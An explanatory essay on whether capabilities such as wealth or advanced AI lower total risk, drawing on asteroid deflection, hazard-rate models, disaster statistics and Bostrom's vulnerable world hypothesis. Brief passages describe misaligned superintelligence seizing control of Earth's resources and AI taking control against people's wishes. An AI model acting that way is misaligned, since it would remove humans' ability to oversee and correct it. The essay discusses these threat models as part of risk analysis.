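# Can a powerful AI make other risks easier to manage?

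## What does it mean to manage risks with a capability?

New technology can increase or reduce the dangers a society faces. The biology behind vaccines would also let someone build a worse virus. Much of the debate about advanced AI concerns both effects. A powerful AI might help people prevent pandemics and wars, but it might also be the most dangerous thing they ever build. The problem is older than AI, and asteroid deflection is a simple example.

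In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994), the planetary scientists Sagan and Ostro estimate that an asteroid impact with global consequences happens about once every 500,000 years, which means odds of about one in 5,000 per century. Such an impact might kill 1.5 billion people, mostly through starvation and disease. Engineers could in principle prevent one by setting off a series of nuclear explosions near the asteroid to deflect it. But anyone able to do this could also steer a harmless asteroid into Earth, which Sagan and Ostro judge to be harder, but not by orders of magnitude. In 1994, astronomers knew of about 100 candidates as large as a kilometre across, and only about one per century would pass close enough to use. A full survey would raise the number of known objects to about 2,000, and an attacker with that catalogue might need no more than a few years to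 find a suitable one and make it hit Earth.

A perfect deflection system would remove a danger of one in 5,000 per century, so it would make people safer only if the chance of somebody causing an impact, by malice or by mistake, stayed below that. Sagan and Ostro thought this chance was unknown but probably much higher. They supported a telescope survey, at an estimated cost of $300 million, but advised against building the deflection system until astronomers had found something to deflect, since the warning would probably come decades before an impact.

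The problem is now called the "deflection dilemma". Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits* revisits it in light of DART, the NASA mission that crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid to shift its orbit. Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, grants that the technology could serve as a weapon but disagrees with the worry in its reply, *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*. The two sides agree on the physics but differ on how likely misuse is, and nobody has data on that. The general question is when a capability that lowers some risks and raises others reduces total risk.

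### The terms

A *capability* is something a society or an AI system can do, whatever the purpose. It is *dual use* if it can be used both to protect and to harm. For example, the same ability to change an asteroid's orbit could steer an asteroid away from Earth or toward it.

A *hazard* is a possible source of serious harm, such as an engineered virus. UNDRR's *Definition*, the official wording from the UN's disaster risk office, covers natural and human-made sources but leaves out armed conflict. Here war counts as a hazard because it is one of the main dangers that a new capability might make better or worse.

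An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An asteroid that killed 1.5 billion people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild.

The *hazard rate* is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. The idea comes from insurance and engineering. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards agency NIST, compares the rate to a speedometer reading because it can change from one instant to the next. NIST uses the term only for things that can't be repaired, where only the first failure matters. That suits existential catastrophe, which can happen only once. For example, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the hazard rate of human extinction from natural causes is below one in 870,000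 per year.

*Cumulative risk* is the hazard rate added up over all future time. One can also add it up over a limited stretch: a steady rate of 0.30% a year comes to 0.30 over a century. This sum is not itself a probability, and it can exceed 1. To get from the sum to a probability, cut the future into short intervals. In each, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on the pacing of AI development, points out, the chance of catastrophe is close to the hazard rate times the length of the interval. Surviving the whole period means surviving every interval in turn, so the survival chances multiply, and in the limit of very short intervals the product is

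$$S = e^{-X},$$

where $X$ is the cumulative risk and $S$ the chance that no catastrophe happens. With $X = 0.30$ the chance of survival is 74%, a little better than the 70% that plain subtraction would give. With $X = 3$, which the same steady rate reaches after a thousand years, it is 5%.

A hazard rate that stays constant forever, however small, makes $X$ infinite and survival impossible in the long run. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that humanity has a chance of lasting only if the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero, and falls fast enough to keep $X$ finite. For example, if a rate of 0.30% a year fell by 1% of its value each year, $X$ would never exceed 0.30, and the 74% chance of survival would hold for all time.

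Two more terms describe how risk builds up. *State risk* continues for as long as a situation lasts. For example, each year that governments keep nuclear arsenals carries some chance of nuclear war. *Transition risk* comes from moving from one level of technology to the next. In slides for a conference talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) give the example of building an AI whose effects are unknown but immediate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called transition risk "step risk" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

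The difference matters most when someone proposes to go slower. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies the distinction to AI development. Developers who slow down spend more months at each level of capability, so they incur more state risk. Their step risk stays the same, because in this model it depends on how far they go, not how fast. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) works through the limiting case, a pause. During a pause there is no step risk, but the state risk of running the existing models continues, and it declines only as safety researchers learn more. In that paper's baseline scenario, development without any pacing has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. This corresponds to a cumulative risk of 1.39, half of it state risk and half step risk. These figures come from a scenario the modellers set up, not from measurements.

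### How a capability helps, and how it hurts

Greater capability can lower risk by providing *spare resources*, meaning wealth, labour and time beyond immediate needs. A country where most people farm to eat cannot pay for a $300 million telescope survey, but a rich country can easily afford one. The money still has to be spent on safety, and rich societies have many other uses for it. Sagan and Ostro imagined a critic who would rather spend it on campaigns against smoking, which then killed about 3 million people a year, compared with about 3,000 a year for asteroid impacts, averaged over a very long period. Whether wealth makes people more willing to pay for safety is therefore an empirical question. In a revision of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) count this willingness as one of two indirect ways growth can reduce risk, the other being that technical solutions arrive earlier.

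Some technical solutions are narrow. An asteroid deflection system, for example, does almost nothing about other risks. The argument for powerful AI relies on *general usefulness*, which means that a capability helps with many different problems, including ones nobody has foreseen. An AI that could do good scientific work would be useful against a new virus this year and a flaw in power-grid software the next, even if its owners had predicted neither. Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made early versions of this argument in the 2000s.

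But a capability can also create new hazards. No one could cause an asteroid impact before people could deflect asteroids, and no government could start a nuclear war before 1945.

A capability can also give *wider access* to hazards that already exist. Sagan and Ostro expected telescopes, heavy rockets and nuclear weapons to spread, so that within a few decades many nations might be able to find an asteroid, compute its orbit and reach it unobtrusively. Some people hoped that if many nations had the technology, each would check the others. Sagan and Ostro thought that this and leaving the technology to the United Nations were both wildly unrealistic. The hazard itself doesn't change, but more people could set it off, so a capability that is tolerable when a few people have it can be intolerable when many do.

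The last way is that *the instrument itself may be dangerous*. This has no counterpart in the asteroid case, because a rocket does nothing until somebody aims it, whereas an AI system chooses its own intermediate steps. The fault is usually called *misalignment*, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Misalignment is a nuisance in an AI that summarises documents, but the serious worry is about *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017) maps the book's central argument, which is that such a system would have the means to take control of Earth's resources, and that almost any final goal would give it a reason to do so.

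One capability often works through several of these routes at once. On Betz's map, cognitive enhancement, the raising of human intelligence by technical means, is both a danger and a protection, because smarter people might build superintelligence sooner but might also work out how to control it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner similarly describe a level of technology at which many people can engineer pathogens, but doctors can also easily detect new diseases and develop vaccines. Whether the hazard rate goes up or down depends on the balance of these effects.

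### An example with invented numbers

The balance is easier to see with figures, and all the figures for the imaginary society that follows are invented. It faces two hazards, an engineered pandemic at 0.20% a year and a nuclear war at 0.10% a year. If the two are independent, the chance of surviving both is the product of the separate chances, by the rule that NIST gives for machines with several parts. Multiplying exponentials means adding their exponents, so the hazard rates add, to 0.30% a year. (Real hazards are not quite independent: a war could wreck the laboratories that would have stopped a pandemic.)

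Suppose a new capability halves both hazards, cutting the total risk by 0.15 percentage points a year. The society becomes safer only if the capability adds less risk than that. If it brings a new hazard of 0.05% a year, the total falls from 0.30% to 0.20%. If it brings one of 0.20% a year, the total rises to 0.35%, and the society is worse off even though both old hazards have halved.

A one-off danger needs different treatment. Suppose that the capability adds no yearly hazard but that introducing it carries a transition risk of 3%. The society pays the 3% at once and then gains 0.15 points a year. Its chances of having survived, with and without the capability, develop like this:

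| Years after introduction | Survival without the capability | Survival with it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.0% | 95.6% |
| 20 | 94.2% | 94.1% |
| 50 | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| 100 | 74.1% | 83.5% |

The lines cross after about 20 years. In general, if the capability removes a yearly hazard $b$, adds a yearly hazard $n$ and carries a transition risk $q$, the time to pay back the transition risk is

$$T = \frac{-\ln(1-q)}{b-n}.$$

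With the numbers above, this is 0.0305 divided by 0.0015, or 20.3 years. A new yearly hazard of 0.05% would increase that to 30 years, and one of 0.10% to 61 years. At 0.15%, the society would never recover its 3%.

The first thing to know about any such capability is how much existing risk it removes. Asteroid deflection removes very little. If impacts happen once in 500,000 years, even a perfect deflection system would take about 15,000 years to offset a transition risk of 3%. A society that already faces large yearly risks can justify a gamble that would be reckless for a safer one. Some of the disagreement about AI is about how dangerous the world would be without it.

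New risk is usually harder to estimate, because a hazard that does not exist yet has no track record. Sagan and Ostro could base the odds of an impact on the orbits of known asteroids and on craters on the Earth and the Moon. For misuse, they had to reason from the fact that men like Hitler and Stalin had come to power in modern states.

The result also depends on whether the protection or the danger comes first. If the society in the example takes the 3% risk today but needs ten years to turn the capability into working defences, it breaks even in year 30 instead of year 20. Ten more years of research before the introduction might make the transition safer, but the society would forgo 1.5 points of protection, at 0.15 points a year. The delay is therefore worthwhile only if the research cuts the transition risk from 3% to about 1.5% or lower. For asteroid deflection, a ten-year delay gives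 up about 0.002 points of protection, which is why Sagan and Ostro could recommend delay with so little hesitation. Two people who accept every other number in the example may still disagree about whether to go ahead now, because one expects ten years of research to halve the transition risk and the other does not.

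## Do richer societies suffer less from hazards?

The invented society halved its hazards by assumption, but wealth is a real capability with one of the longest records, and people can use it against almost any danger. The best-known argument that wealth makes societies safer comes from Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist who criticised the safety regulation of the 1970s and 1980s.

### Wildavsky's case for general resources

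In *Richer is Safer*, Wildavsky (1980) pointed out that between 1870 and 1970 every increase in industrialisation and wealth, except possibly at the highest levels, came with greater safety from accident and disease. In a later version, Wildavsky (1981) added British data in which people with lower incomes had higher death rates at every age. He concluded that a government that attacks hazards one at a time makes particular groups safer but harms society as a whole.

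Wildavsky's book *Searching for Safety* (1988) turned this into a general theory built on two strategies. *Anticipation* means predicting a particular danger and preventing it. *Resilience* means keeping the resources and skills to recover from whatever happens. A city that expects a flood can build a wall, or it can keep money, engineers and hospital beds in reserve. The wall works better if the flood comes, but it does nothing against a fire or an epidemic. Scarlett's obituary of Wildavsky, *In Memoriam*, stresses the danger of choosing wrongly, since money spent on a remote risk can't be used for an unexpected one.

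Anticipation requires people to know both what is coming and what to do about it. According to the sociologist James Short's review essay *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when people knew both well. If they knew either poorly, he expected prevention to waste resources and perhaps do more harm than good.

For example, suppose a society faces 100 equally likely dangers and can either block ten of them completely or keep a reserve that halves the damage from any of them. Blocking ten dangers removes 10% of the expected damage, while the reserve removes 50%. If scientists can narrow the list to 20 dangers, the two strategies remove equal shares of the damage. If they can narrow it to 15, blocking ten removes 67%, so prevention is better.

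Wildavsky also thought that societies learn to handle danger by meeting it in small doses. He called this the "rule of sacrifice", meaning that the stability of a whole system depends on its parts taking risks and sometimes failing. For example, companies go bankrupt and others in the economy learn from their mistakes. Wildavsky (1979), *Trial Without Error*, is a letter dated four days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident began. In it, he denied that the accident refuted his view that taking no risks is the greatest risk of all.

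The argument fails for harms that a society cannot recover from. A reserve that halves the damage is useful only if people survive to use it, and the rule of sacrifice assumes that a failure stays within one part of the system. Wildavsky recognized this limit ten years before the book, when he and Weiner wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978) that people need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from when the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause catastrophe. Existential catastrophe is the extreme case, and some technological hazards might also be irreversible.

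How far this weakens his position depends on how unknown the worst dangers are. Baum (2015) argues in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* that threats are rarely completely unknown, and that neither strategy has a general advantage against them. Baum's summary of the paper gives the example of Venice, which responded to the plague by quarantining incoming ships. Venetians could see that plague arrived by sea without knowing what caused it, and the quarantine could count as either strategy.

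The case for wealth is also broader than the case for resilience, because money can pay for anticipation as well. The telescope survey that Sagan and Ostro supported, for example, is pure anticipation. If resilience fails against the worst hazards, spare resources still help, but only if people spend them before the disaster.

Short objects to Wildavsky's reading of the historical record, arguing that better health came partly from governments that monitored public health and acted early, which is anticipation. In his review of *Searching for Safety*, Katzman (1988) accepts that richer is safer on average but doubts that each further increase in wealth helps. He notes that people in relatively poor Utah lived much longer than people in wealthier Nevada, and he attributes the difference to the way of life that wealth can bring, including stress, alcohol and too little exercise.

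### The disaster record

Deaths from natural disasters are a cleaner test than overall death rates, because national income has little influence on where an earthquake or a storm strikes. *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (Kahn, 2005) compared annual disaster deaths in 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Richer countries had as many disasters as poorer ones but fewer deaths from them, so the difference must come from how well people were protected. According to *Report on human cost of natural disasters*, which summarizes figures from the international disaster database EM-DAT, an average disaster killed 332 people in low-income countries and 105 in high-income ones.

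Formetta and Feyen (2019), in *Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards*, studied how the danger from weather disasters changed over time. They used records from the reinsurance company Munich Re of 16,412 disasters between 1980 and 2016, including floods, storms, droughts, heatwaves and cold spells. These disasters killed 815,293 people and caused about $2.6 trillion of damage in 2016 dollars.

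The records give the centre of each disaster but not its extent. Formetta and Feyen therefore drew a circle around each centre and used maps of population and income to estimate how many people and how much economic output lay inside. They divided deaths by the number of people exposed to get a mortality rate, and damage by exposed output to get a loss rate. They repeated the calculation with radii of 50, 100, 200 and 400 km, and the trends stayed much the same.

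Between 1980–1989 and 2007–2016, the average mortality rate fell by a factor of about 6.5 and the loss rate by a factor of nearly 5. Both rates were lower at higher incomes, and the benefit of extra income was largest for the poorest countries. Poorer countries also improved faster. Their mortality rate had been roughly 11 times that of richer countries in the 1980s, and by the end it was 4.4 times as high. The remaining gap depends heavily on the hazard:

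| Hazard, 2007–2016 | Mortality rate, poorer countries relative to richer | Loss rate, poorer countries relative to richer |
|---|---|---|
| General floods | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| Coastal floods | 9 times | 3.2 times |
| Wind | 9 times | about 10 times |
| All hazards studied | 4.4 times | almost 4 times |

Formetta and Feyen suggest that coastal defences are so expensive that a country may need a certain level of wealth to build and maintain them. Protection against wind requires better building standards over large areas.

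Although the mortality rate fell, more people and property were exposed to hazards, and reporting improved. Yearly deaths in the same records therefore show no significant trend, while yearly damage grew by about $2.6 billion each year. Deaths did fall over a longer period. Our World in Data's *The world has become more resilient to disasters* cites the World Meteorological Organization's finding that deaths from weather and climate disasters dropped almost threefold between 1970 and 2019.

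Formetta and Feyen's averaging method is the biggest weakness of their study as evidence about catastrophes. For each year, hazard and income group, they took the median rate, then averaged those medians over ten years. This describes a typical disaster well, but one event that kills 100,000 people barely changes a median. Better reporting might also lower the median by adding small, less deadly events that earlier records missed. The EM-DAT summary, which includes earthquakes and tsunamis, is less encouraging about extreme disasters. Deaths rose to an average of more than 99,700 a year in 2004–2013, and the trend was still upward when the three worst disasters of that decade were excluded.

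Heatwaves are an exception to the pattern. Recorded mortality was higher in richer countries, probably in part because poorer countries fail to record many heat deaths. But the European heatwave of 2003 killed 68,312 people and the Russian one of 2010 killed 56,000, together about 15% of all the deaths in the study. Rich countries can still be badly prepared for an unusual hazard. The records contain no deaths from drought, so the study can't show how much wealth protects people from famine.

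It is also unclear how much of the protection comes from wealth itself. Kahn found that democracies and countries with better institutions also suffer fewer deaths, and many rich countries are democracies with good institutions. Formetta and Feyen name education, inequality and infrastructure as other possible influences. If much of the protection comes from institutions, a society that suddenly became rich through AI might not be as well protected as today's rich countries.

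More recently, Hill, Gorgulu and colleagues (2025) looked within countries. In *One-fifth of the world's population at high risk from climate-related hazards*, they combine the vulnerability of individual households with their local exposure to four kinds of extreme event. They estimate that a fifth of the world's population is still at high risk, even after the long decline in mortality rates.

These studies provide little evidence about hazards that wealth itself creates. Kahn could treat disasters as arriving independently of income, but an engineered virus exists only if somebody has the knowledge and equipment to make it. Even for the weather, a mortality rate per exposed person leaves out any increase in the number of storms and floods. If economic growth made floods twice as frequent but halved the deaths in each, the mortality rate would fall sharply while just as many people died.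 Development can also increase the danger directly. Formetta and Feyen mention that people in many poorer countries have cleared protective coastal mangroves to make room for buildings and fish farms. In the terms of the earlier example, the disaster studies help estimate $b$, the yearly hazard that a capability removes, but contain almost no information about $n$, the yearly hazard it adds, or $q$, the risk of introducing it.

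### Why people spend more on safety as they get richer

Wealth protects people partly because they tend to choose to spend a larger share of their income on staying alive as they get richer. Health care is the clearest example. *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (Hall and Jones, 2007) reports that health care rose from 5.2% of total spending in the United States in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000, while life expectancy rose from 68.2 to 76.9 years. Jones notes in *Life and Growth* that the share has risen in every OECD country with data, so American institutions are not the whole explanation.

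Hall and Jones explain the trend by how quickly people tire of other goods. Someone who owns two cars gains little from a third, but an extra year of life is another year in which to enjoy everything they own. In the simplest version of their model, a person's lifetime wellbeing is the number of years they live multiplied by the wellbeing of each year. With the degree of satiation that Hall and Jones consider most realistic, the wellbeing of a year with consumption $c$ is

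$$u(c) = b - \frac{1}{c},$$

where the constant $b$ (unrelated to the hazard above) is a base level that makes life worth living. More consumption always helps, but less and less, and $u$ never exceeds $b$. To find what a year of life is worth in goods, divide its wellbeing by the wellbeing that one more unit of consumption would add:

$$\frac{u(c)}{u'(c)} = bc^2 - c.$$

If $b = 1$, for example, a year of life at a consumption of 4 is worth 12, or three years' consumption. At a consumption of 8, it is worth 56, or seven years' consumption. A person who becomes twice as rich is therefore willing to give up a larger share of income for the same gain in life expectancy.

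Whether richer societies should spend a larger share on health depends on how much the extra money improves it. Hall and Jones estimate that a 10% increase in health inputs improves health status (the inverse of the death rate, leaving out accidents and homicides) by 2.5% to 4% among the very young and the middle-aged, but by only about 0.4% among the oldest. The best share for health rises if people's interest in other goods declines faster than the returns to medicine. This happens in most of their projections, and the best share exceeds 30% by 2050. If people tire of consumption more slowly, the best share falls over time.

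These calculations estimate what a society should spend to maximise welfare, so they don't predict what governments will do. The supporting evidence is mixed. Hall and Jones cite studies in which the value people place on their lives grows about twice as fast as income, and others in which national health spending grows faster than income. Among individual Americans, however, health spending rises much less than proportionally with income. Hall and Jones suspect that insurance hides the effect by limiting people's choices. Trammell and Aschenbrenner rely on a similar willingness to pay for safety in their model of growth and existential risk.

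### Why the money may not go to safety

Health care is a favourable case, because the person who pays for heart surgery is the one who lives longer. Protection against catastrophe also benefits people who don't pay for it. A country that pays to detect new viruses early protects other countries too, so each has a reason to let the others pay. Voters also notice a new hospital more readily than a pandemic that was prevented. An AI company that moves computing power from its next product to safety research bears the whole expense, while its competitors and the public share the benefit. A society can therefore become much richer and still spend very little on its worst risks.

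Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that governments should spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies this spending, so governments don't need to appeal to the enormous number of people who might live in the future, as many arguments for preventing human extinction do.

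Hall and Jones value a *statistical life* at $3 million, near the low end of published estimates. Saving a statistical life means preventing one death on average among many people who each face a small risk. If 1,000 people each pay $3,000 to lower their own chance of dying by 0.1 percentage points, together they pay $3 million to prevent one expected death. A programme that lowered the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all of the roughly 330 million people in the United States, also by 0.1 percentage points, would prevent 330,000 expected deaths. At $3 million each, that would be worth about $1 trillion to the Americans alive today.

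The world is clearly rich enough to prepare adequately for pandemics. The World Bank and the World Health Organization estimated in 2022 that this would cost about $31 billion a year worldwide, or roughly $4 per person, and that international funding fell short by about $10.5 billion a year.

Wildavsky would have asked how anyone knows that a programme lowers the risk by 0.1 points. If it lowers the risk by only a thousandth of that, the programme is worth $1 billion, and a government that spends $100 billion on it wastes nearly all the money. His doubts apply most to programmes against hazards that nobody understands well, and AI may be one of those hazards. They apply less to programmes against pandemics, because doctors already know that early detection and vaccines work.

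A more optimistic reply is that a rich society doesn't need to spend in advance, because it can spend quickly once a danger becomes obvious. In May 2020, for example, the US government launched Operation Warp Speed, a programme to develop and manufacture Covid-19 vaccines, with almost $10 billion. Regulators authorised the first vaccine in December, far sooner than most experts had thought possible. Wildavsky could have cited this as a strong example of resilience, and a poor country could not have paid for it.

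But close to 300,000 Americans had already died of Covid-19 by then. The vaccines also came so quickly because scientists had spent years studying coronaviruses and developing the mRNA method used in the first one. Ten billion dollars could speed up trials and pay for factories, but it could not have bought those years of research in the spring of 2020. A late surge in spending works best when the first shock is survivable and much of the slow research is already done.

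## How does greater capability create new hazards?

The disaster record leaves out most hazards that people create. Researchers may discover something too dangerous to control, or make discoveries faster than governments can respond to them. Protective systems can also fail in new ways, or encourage people to take more risks.

### Discoveries that nobody can take back

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn and never being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

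Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough. Szilard could have asked other physicists to stop publishing, but he would have had to explain why, which would have spread the secret. The US government could have closed every physics department, but some of the expelled students would have guessed the reason, and foreign physicists would have found the method themselves. After a few cities had been destroyed, the government might have confiscated glass and batteries, but there would still have been broken glass all over the country. In Bostrom's optimistic version of this scenario, people abandon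 the cities and live without electricity under constant surveillance.

In 1933, nothing obvious ruled out cheap nuclear weapons. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that a one-kilotonne explosion releases about as much energy as $50,000 worth of electricity, so energy is not what makes nuclear weapons expensive. He also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium. Its inhabitants might never have seen a fire, because carbon dioxide puts out ordinary ones. But magnesium burns hot enough to break up carbon dioxide and use its oxygen, so anyone with a strong spark and a little oxygen could set the planet's surface alight. The inhabitants would not suspect this until they had learned a lot of chemistry. Nielsen argues that such a process could exist on Earth even though it has never occurred naturally, because natural processes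 try combinations at random, while a scientist who understands the chemistry can look directly for the dangerous one.

Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade, so it can be much less than an existential catastrophe. In the semi-anarchic default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone opposes, and countries have no reliable way to solve global problems when their vital security interests are at stake. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual",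 would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He describes four kinds of vulnerability, which differ in who does the damage and why:

| Bostrom's scenario | Who causes the devastation | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Easy nukes" (Type 1) | Individuals or small groups | Mass destruction has become easy, and a few people want it |
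| "Safe first strike" (Type 2a) | Powerful states | Each has a strong incentive to attack first |
| "Worse global warming" (Type 2b) | Very many ordinary people | Each gains from doing slight harm, and the harm adds up |
| "Surprising strangelets" (Type 0) | People acting with normal care | The technology has a hidden danger |

The danger in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario depends on how many people would use such a weapon. If one person in a million would destroy a city given the means, a world of 8 billion contains 8,000 such people. The weapon need not be very easy to make if a single use does enough damage. Most cities might survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build a small nuclear bomb, but Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years if the same effort produced a virus that killed billions.

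Reducing the number of willing attackers helps surprisingly little, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. Suppose the number could be anywhere from one to 100,000, with each tenfold step equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers then makes a difference in only about 6% of cases, because a factor of two is 0.30 of a tenfold step and there are five steps. Bostrom estimates 5% to 10%.

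The other scenarios also resemble real events. During the Cold War, strategists widely believed that neither superpower could find all of the other's missile submarines, so whoever attacked first could expect retaliation. They may have been wrong, since a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet said that for a time the Americans knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were. If both governments had thought submarines were easy to track, each would have had a reason to strike first because the other might. Bostrom notes that better sensors, drones and AI now threaten to weaken nuclear deterrence, especially for countries with small arsenals. In the "worse global warming" scenario, the temperature rises by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. Bostrom suspects that a private gain of less than 1% of income would tempt half the world's population to contribute to such a disaster.

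Strangelets are hypothetical particles of "strange matter", and in one scenario a physics experiment starts a process that converts the whole planet into it. Physicists consider this extraordinarily unlikely, but their calculations are sometimes wrong. In 1954, American scientists expected a thermonuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons, and at most 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists had also calculated, correctly, that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

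### Ways out of a vulnerable world

Bostrom considers four ways to make such a world safe. Stopping all technological development would itself be a catastrophe, although researchers can avoid particularly dangerous work, such as developing cheaper methods of enriching uranium. Changing people's motives would protect us only partly. The remaining options are policing good enough to stop almost any individual and global governance strong enough to restrain states. Preventing "easy nukes" would mainly require policing, while preventing a "safe first strike" would mainly require governance. A virus that one person could release would require both, because no country could be allowed to opt out.

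Such policing might mean that everyone wears a camera and a microphone, and AI software checks the recordings in real time. Bostrom calls this a "High-tech Panopticon" and estimates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. A dictator would find the same equipment very useful, and Bostrom does not claim that the protection is worth that danger. But he argues that governments can't wait until they need such protection, because a dangerous recipe could spread within days or even hours, while a surveillance system or a treaty takes years to set up.

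The record so far is more encouraging. No one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, only nine states have them, and no terrorist group is believed to have had one. Governments also used an international treaty to phase out chlorofluorocarbons, which were destroying the ozone layer. But scholars disagree about how much of this was luck. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two, while the political scientist John Mueller thinks the danger was always very low. Some people discount the whole record because if civilisation had died out, nobody would be around to study it. This objection is strong for extinction but much weaker for devastation in Bostrom's sense, since a war that killed 15% of humanity would leave most people alive to record it.

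The small number of people who want to cause a global catastrophe is reassuring only as long as each of them can do limited damage. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, correctly objects that there are not many such people, but Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects to the urn metaphor itself. New technologies build on older ones, so he thinks researchers could map the possible technologies in advance, find the black balls and leave them in the urn. They wouldn't need to know every detail, just as a good car mechanic can know how the main groups of parts work together and which are likely to fail without knowing every part. Bostrom partly agrees, and suggests that the balls might have textures that give clues to their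 colour. But it is hard to know how far ahead anyone can see. Szilard had his idea after reading that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, had dismissed energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". A map drawn in 1933 would probably have missed the danger too if Rutherford could not see it.

The opposite view, which Nielsen calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, is that people are extremely unlikely to find capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. He points out that physics alone doesn't determine which hypothesis is true. Whether a virus can start a pandemic, for example, depends on the immune systems it meets. New protective technology can therefore make a dangerous discovery harmless, and Bostrom likewise allows that vulnerabilities can close as well as open. The danger is greatest between the discovery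 and the development of protection against it.

### A century of progress in ten years

Advanced AI might leave people less time to respond to each discovery. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They estimate that each year human research effort grows by about 4%, while AI research effort grows at least 25-fold, with a factor of 10 from more efficient software and a factor of 2.5 from additional computing power. This growth makes little difference to overall progress while AI does a small share of research, but a very large difference once AI does as much research as people do.

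Research progress grows more slowly than research effort, because discoveries become harder to make and parallel researchers duplicate each other's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to grow at least 600-fold to fit a century's progress into a decade. In their conservative scenario, once AI research effort matches human effort, it grows five-fold each year, or about ten-million-fold over ten years.

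Much research also requires slow experiments, and a drug trial takes years however clever the researchers are. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required growth to 10,000-fold, still far less than ten million. That allowance is a guess, and some experiments may delay progress no matter how much thinking researchers add. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in fields that rely on reasoning and simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology. This unevenness may be more dangerous than the speed. Software that helps design a virus could improve within months, while a vaccine against that virus would still need human trials.

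To show what a century of progress in a decade would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse replay the twentieth century at ten times its actual speed. Scientists discover nuclear fission in the middle of 1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier. The speed matters because people would not think or negotiate any faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the situation to a normal century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

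MacAskill and Moorhouse list many "grand challenges" that rapid AI-driven progress would bring. One is that AI systems might take control against people's wishes. Another is new weapons, such as insect-sized drones, enough of which to kill everyone on Earth could fit inside one large aircraft hangar. Some old hazards would grow even without new discoveries, because a much larger industry could build much larger nuclear arsenals. Dictators today need soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, which an automated army would not do. Governments would also have to decide what rights AI systems should have, who may claim resources in space, and how to protect public debate from AI that is extremely good at persuasion. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the yearly risk of global catastrophe would be significantly higher for many years, though they don't claim that rapid progress would be worse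 overall than slow progress.

### What later AI can and cannot solve

One argument against preparing for these hazards now is that if superintelligence is misaligned, the other problems won't matter, and if it is aligned, it can solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems, such as drug discovery, where AI may soon work much faster than people searching by hand. They also see little value in most early work on nanotechnology, because the technology will probably arrive late.

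Some problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a government or an AI company. Any superintelligence built later would belong to that group, so nobody else could ask it to restore the balance of power.

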